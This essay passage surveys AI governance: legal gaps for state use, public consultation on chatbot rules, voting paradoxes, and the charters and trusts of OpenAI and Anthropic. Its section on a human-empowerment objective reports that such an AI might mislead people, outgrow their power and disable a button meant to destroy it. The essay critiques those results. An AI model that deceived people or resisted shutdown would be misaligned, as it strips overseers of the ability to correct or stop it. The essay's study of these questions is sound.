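Laws enforced by a government offer the least protection against that government. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A head of state who planned to use AI against opponents would face few obstacles in either law, and could try to use the powers it grants against companies that refused to help. The Department of Defense did something similar when it applied a law about supply chain risks to Anthropic. A regulator that can order a model off the market could threaten to do so unless the developer removed a safeguard.

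Even without any such plan, ordinary agencies can fail to oversee their own use of AI. In 2023, the State Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in New York City's agencies. Three years later, the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

Still, a public official exposed both of the city's failures. He could do so because he works for the state and the mayor can't dismiss him. Similarly, the Dutch data protection authority found that another part of the Dutch state had broken the law. Such bodies work slowly, and neither of these could force a government to obey if it was determined not to. They are most useful while courts and elections still work, because judges and voters can act on their reports. That is a reason to give several independent bodies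 the power to inspect AI companies, so that a leader who wanted to misuse that power would have to control them all.

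## Whether the public can set the goals and companies can be bound to them

Most of the new laws let whoever controls an AI system choose its objective. Kasy wants the people affected by a system to make that choice. He thinks a national election every four years is far too blunt for this, because hiring software, school admissions programs and police patrol plans each affect different people. Some AI companies instead commit themselves to a public purpose through their charters, trusts and published policies.

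### A council for the benefits agency

Kasy prefers sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts choose juries. A council of people affected by an AI system would meet regularly, learn how the system works, hear from all sides and then decide what the system should maximise.

The invented benefits agency searched widely for overpaid claimants because it didn't count the harm to innocent people. With a council, parliament would still decide who qualifies for benefits and how much the agency may spend. The council would decide what counts as harm to someone wrongly flagged, and how much a euro of that harm should count against a euro recovered. The agency's engineers would build the model, and an audit office would check that the model maximised what the council had chosen.

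The council wouldn't have to agree on an exact value. With the agency's old model, the narrow search is better at any value above 36 cents, so members who put the value at 50 cents, one euro and three euros could all vote for it.

Agreeing on who should sit on the council would be harder. In a country of 10 million adults, the 100,000 claimants make up 1% of the adult population. A council of 100 adults drawn at random would have one claimant on average, and a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of having none. Reserving half the seats for claimants would solve that problem, but taxpayers could then complain that the people under investigation were setting the terms. Kasy asks for a representative set of "stakeholders", which doesn't settle how to divide the seats, and whoever decides that has a large influence on the result.

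He also likes liquid democracy, in which everyone may vote on an issue or hand their vote to someone else, who may pass it on. This suits people who care about a decision but have no time to study it. But a few popular delegates can collect a great many votes. The German Pirate Party tried such a system online in the early 2010s, and a linguistics professor who held no party office became one of its most influential members.

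### Who would make the agency listen

A council's decision matters only if the agency has to follow it. Kasy told the Stone Center that ethics courses for engineers won't be enough, because a company that makes its money from advertising will still need to sell ads. He would start with people who can already put pressure on controllers, such as workers who label training data, gig workers managed by software, and consumers. Laws would come later, first requiring controllers to disclose their objectives and then giving councils a say in them, possibly a binding one.

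That order is risky, because AI may replace many of these workers before they have won the laws.

Kasy cites Ireland as a precedent. Randomly chosen citizens there debated same-sex marriage and abortion, and recommended allowing same-sex marriage and liberalising abortion law. Politicians held a third of the seats in the body that considered marriage, while the later body on abortion was made up entirely of citizens apart from the chair. Both bodies could only advise. The government put the two questions to referendums, in 2015 and 2018, and voters approved the changes. But it never held a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, which the first body had also recommended. Ireland is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can deal with a divisive subject, but weaker evidence that those in power will follow advice they dislike.

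Germany's works councils are a more binding example. Employees elect the council, which has to agree to any guidelines the employer uses to select staff. A 2021 law made clear that this also applies when AI helps draw up the guidelines. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. This gives workers a say over something close to a hiring program's objective. But job applicants don't elect the works council, and current employees may have different interests.

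### Asking the public about chatbots

AI companies have tried consulting the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the sample roughly matched American adults by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules and added 1,127 of their own. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that training models on written principles, as Anthropic does, made it easier for the public to understand and influence a model's behaviour.

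The researchers looked for rules with support in every group by multiplying the groups' levels of support, so that a larger group couldn't outvote a smaller one. If 95% of a group of 700 people and 30% of a group of 300 support a rule, it has about 76% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.29. A rule with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56. This method finds common ground, but it drops the rules the groups disagree on most, which are the ones that need a political decision.

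In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But the researchers merged and reworded the public's principles before training, and a different team might have produced a different model from the same votes.

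Anthropic had no obligation to use the results and treated the project as an experiment. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

OpenAI ran a larger international exercise in 2025, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the rules in its Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political, sexual and graphic content, and on criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

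The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. The model that applied the rules had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules. OpenAI also chose the requests in advance.

OpenAI staff reviewed the proposed changes to the rules, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had some good reasons for not adopting every change, since a person who ranks one answer isn't asked to consider what would happen if millions of people received the same kind of political message. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough.

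Meta gave participants more time to deliberate, but it too kept the final decision for itself. In 2023, working with Stanford researchers, it brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots in small groups and question experts.

In these exercises, people mostly gave their views on how a chatbot should behave. They couldn't decide whether the company should build a more powerful model or whom it should sell one to. Even a binding vote on Claude's constitution wouldn't have covered military use. Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution doesn't govern military deployments, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

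Polls suggest that the public has views on these larger questions. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites one in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Respondents didn't have to weigh these measures against what they might lose, such as an earlier cure for a disease. Still, such large majorities are some evidence that the public agrees enough to give some direction.

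### When majorities go in circles

Agreeing on a direction is easier than agreeing on a full objective. Suppose a city wants an AI assistant for its health clinics and asks residents whether the first priority should be protecting patients' privacy, keeping the price low or giving access to as many people as possible. Residents fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
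|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Price | Access |
| B | Price | Access | Privacy |
| C | Access | Privacy | Price |

Groups A and C prefer privacy to price. Groups A and B prefer price to access. But groups B and C prefer access to privacy. So whichever option the city chooses, two-thirds of residents would prefer a specific alternative.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can then pick the winner. If residents first choose between privacy and price, privacy wins and then loses to access. If they start with price and access, price wins and then loses to privacy. The option introduced last always wins. A company that consults the public could steer the result in the same way without changing any votes, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to write the questions.

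Such cycles aren't inevitable. If a very large number of people ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 9% of the time. With ten options, about 49% of the time no option would beat all the others. Real opinions aren't random, and cycles seem rarer in practice, but an AI system's objective can involve many more than three considerations.

Deliberation is one remedy, and it can work even if people still disagree. Suppose group C learns that clinics with expensive software will have to close on some days, and makes price its second choice instead of privacy. The three groups still have different favourites, but price now beats both other options by two to one. This works because everyone can now see price as a compromise between privacy and access. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that deliberation tends to bring people's rankings closer to this kind of pattern, especially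 on subjects they hadn't thought much about. But a facilitator who decides which facts people hear can also influence which compromise they reach.

A city could instead remove one option from the vote. If the law guaranteed patients' privacy, residents would choose only between price and access, and price would win. Rights can also protect a small minority that a majority might be willing to harm, such as the claimants who made up 1% of the population. But someone still has to decide which rights to guarantee, and the people who care most about access may object that privacy got special treatment.

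In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) suggest avoiding a single objective where possible. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI systems to help people flourish, but they want users and communities to decide what that means for themselves and many separate bodies to oversee the systems. One user could ask for an assistant that follows instructions without comment, and another for one that holds her to her long-term plans. This is sensible where the user bears most of the consequences, but it doesn't help a claimant flagged by an agency's software, because the agency is the user.

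### Preserving everyone's power to pursue their own goals

A more radical proposal would have AI systems protect people's ability to reach their goals, whatever those are. Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a system could do this without knowing what anyone wants. It would need a model of how the world works and of how people behave when they have a particular goal.

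The system first estimates each person's chance C of reaching each of a wide range of possible goals, and counts a goal for less if it takes longer to reach. It then calculates the person's power in bits:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₖ²).

Someone who could certainly reach any one of eight goals would have log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If her chance of reaching each was only 50%, she would have log₂(8 × 0.5²), or 1 bit. Squaring the chances makes a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones.

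To combine the power of n people, the system calculates

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where ξ determines how strongly the measure favours the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1, a landlord has 10 bits and a tenant has 2. Giving the landlord 5 more bits would raise P only from 1.99 to 2.00, but giving the tenant 1 more would raise it to 2.99. With ξ at 10, no gain to as many as 1,023 people with 1 bit each could justify taking away another such person's last bit. The full measure also takes account of the future and prefers steady, predictable power to power that comes and goes.

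Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to minimal rights that no majority may override. It also addresses the fear that AI will make most people powerless, because a system with this objective would have a reason to prevent that.

In simple mathematical models, such a system offers people many options, but not so many that they choose badly. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, it asks for confirmation once before acting. It also makes binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

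But Heitzig and Potham admit that the AI might also behave in worse ways. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It could gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. It would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to pause it too often or to lose too much while it was paused. In most versions of their model, it would disable a button that allowed people to destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help.

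They aren't sure these effects are bad, since the effects occur only when they increase people's power by the measure. That is a weak defence, because the measure may be wrong. They say it will almost certainly miss subtle but important aspects of power, which is why they don't want a system to maximise it too strictly. If the measure had a serious flaw, people might need to destroy the system, and the system's own calculations would favour stopping them.

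The proposal also leaves a political choice, because somebody has to set ξ and so decide how much a powerful person's gain can make up for a weak person's loss. So far, the evidence consists of proofs and small models, with no experiments on real people. A company that makes money by keeping people dependent on its product would have little reason to adopt this objective unless someone could force it to.

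### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a business to raise money. In October 2025, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a public purpose. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that this followed months of tense negotiations with California's attorney general. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a stake then worth $130 billion.

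The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions on OpenAI. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

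These powers are strong on paper, and two elected officials can go to court to defend them. The main weakness is that when the arrangement began, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI's original non-profit, sued to enforce its purpose. He asked for as much as $150 billion in damages, the removal of Sam Altman and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to reject his claims unanimously, and the judge dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

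The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk announced an appeal, and a separate question about competition law remained open. He runs a rival AI company, which makes him a poor representative of the public. Most people who think OpenAI has neglected its mission can't sue, so they have to persuade an attorney general to act.

OpenAI's non-profit board has openly overruled the company's management once, when it dismissed Altman in 2023. The board said he hadn't been consistently candid with it, and didn't present the dismissal as a dispute about profit. Staff forced it to reverse the decision within days by threatening to leave. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but its own safety staff explained that decision, so it doesn't show whether the foundation would stop a release that management wanted.

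### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its purpose, as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". To protect this purpose, Anthropic created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus explains how the company divides control.

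| Share | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of ordinary votes in total |
| Class F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes, including those for three of the seven directors |
| Class T | The trust | Election and removal of the other four directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
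| Class N | Mainly partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. The company's prospectus warns shareholders that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This arrangement gives managers much more freedom than O'Reilly assumed when he described companies as machines for raising shareholder value.

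The four directors elected by Anthropic's trust could outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, a dispute could end as OpenAI's did in 2023, with the dismissed chief executive reinstated, except that the founders would have a legal way to win. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary good governance than to AI safety.

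The founders' extra votes are not permanent. If fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then have much more influence, but that could be decades away.

Outsiders have little power to enforce any of this. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's promise to balance shareholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct." But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which was about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A worker who lost her job to Claude would be materially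 affected but would have no right to sue over the balance.

The trust is not publicly known to have overruled a commercial interest. Anthropic gave up valuable business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but its chief executive made that decision, so the refusal is better evidence of his views than of the trust's power.

A company that shareholders don't control still faces commercial pressure. By the time it listed, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and raised more by listing, so it could afford a short pause in development. A long pause would leave it unable to pay for the computing power it has committed to.

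### A promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised in it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't good enough for them. Supporters often cited this as evidence that a company could put safety ahead of profit. On 24 February 2026, the same day that Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, a new version without that promise took effect. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

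Nobody outside Anthropic could have prevented this, because the policy was voluntary and the company's board could change it after consulting the trust. California can now fine a developer for breaking its published safety plan, but not for replacing it with a weaker one.

Anthropic's reason has merit, because if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the world may end up with equally powerful AI from the careless company. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. If two equally advanced companies both adopt it, neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if both think their safeguards are inadequate. If one is four months ahead, it can pause for at most about four months before losing its lead.

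A promise to pause whenever the other leading companies do the same would avoid this problem. thezvi finds roughly this position in Anthropic's prospectus, since the company wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI can help build better AI. Investors who bought shares on that basis have a reason to oppose a slowdown, though they can't outvote the founders.

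A joint pause also faces legal obstacles. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Austin notes that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the stockbrokers' body and can overrule it, but no agency has that power over the new one.
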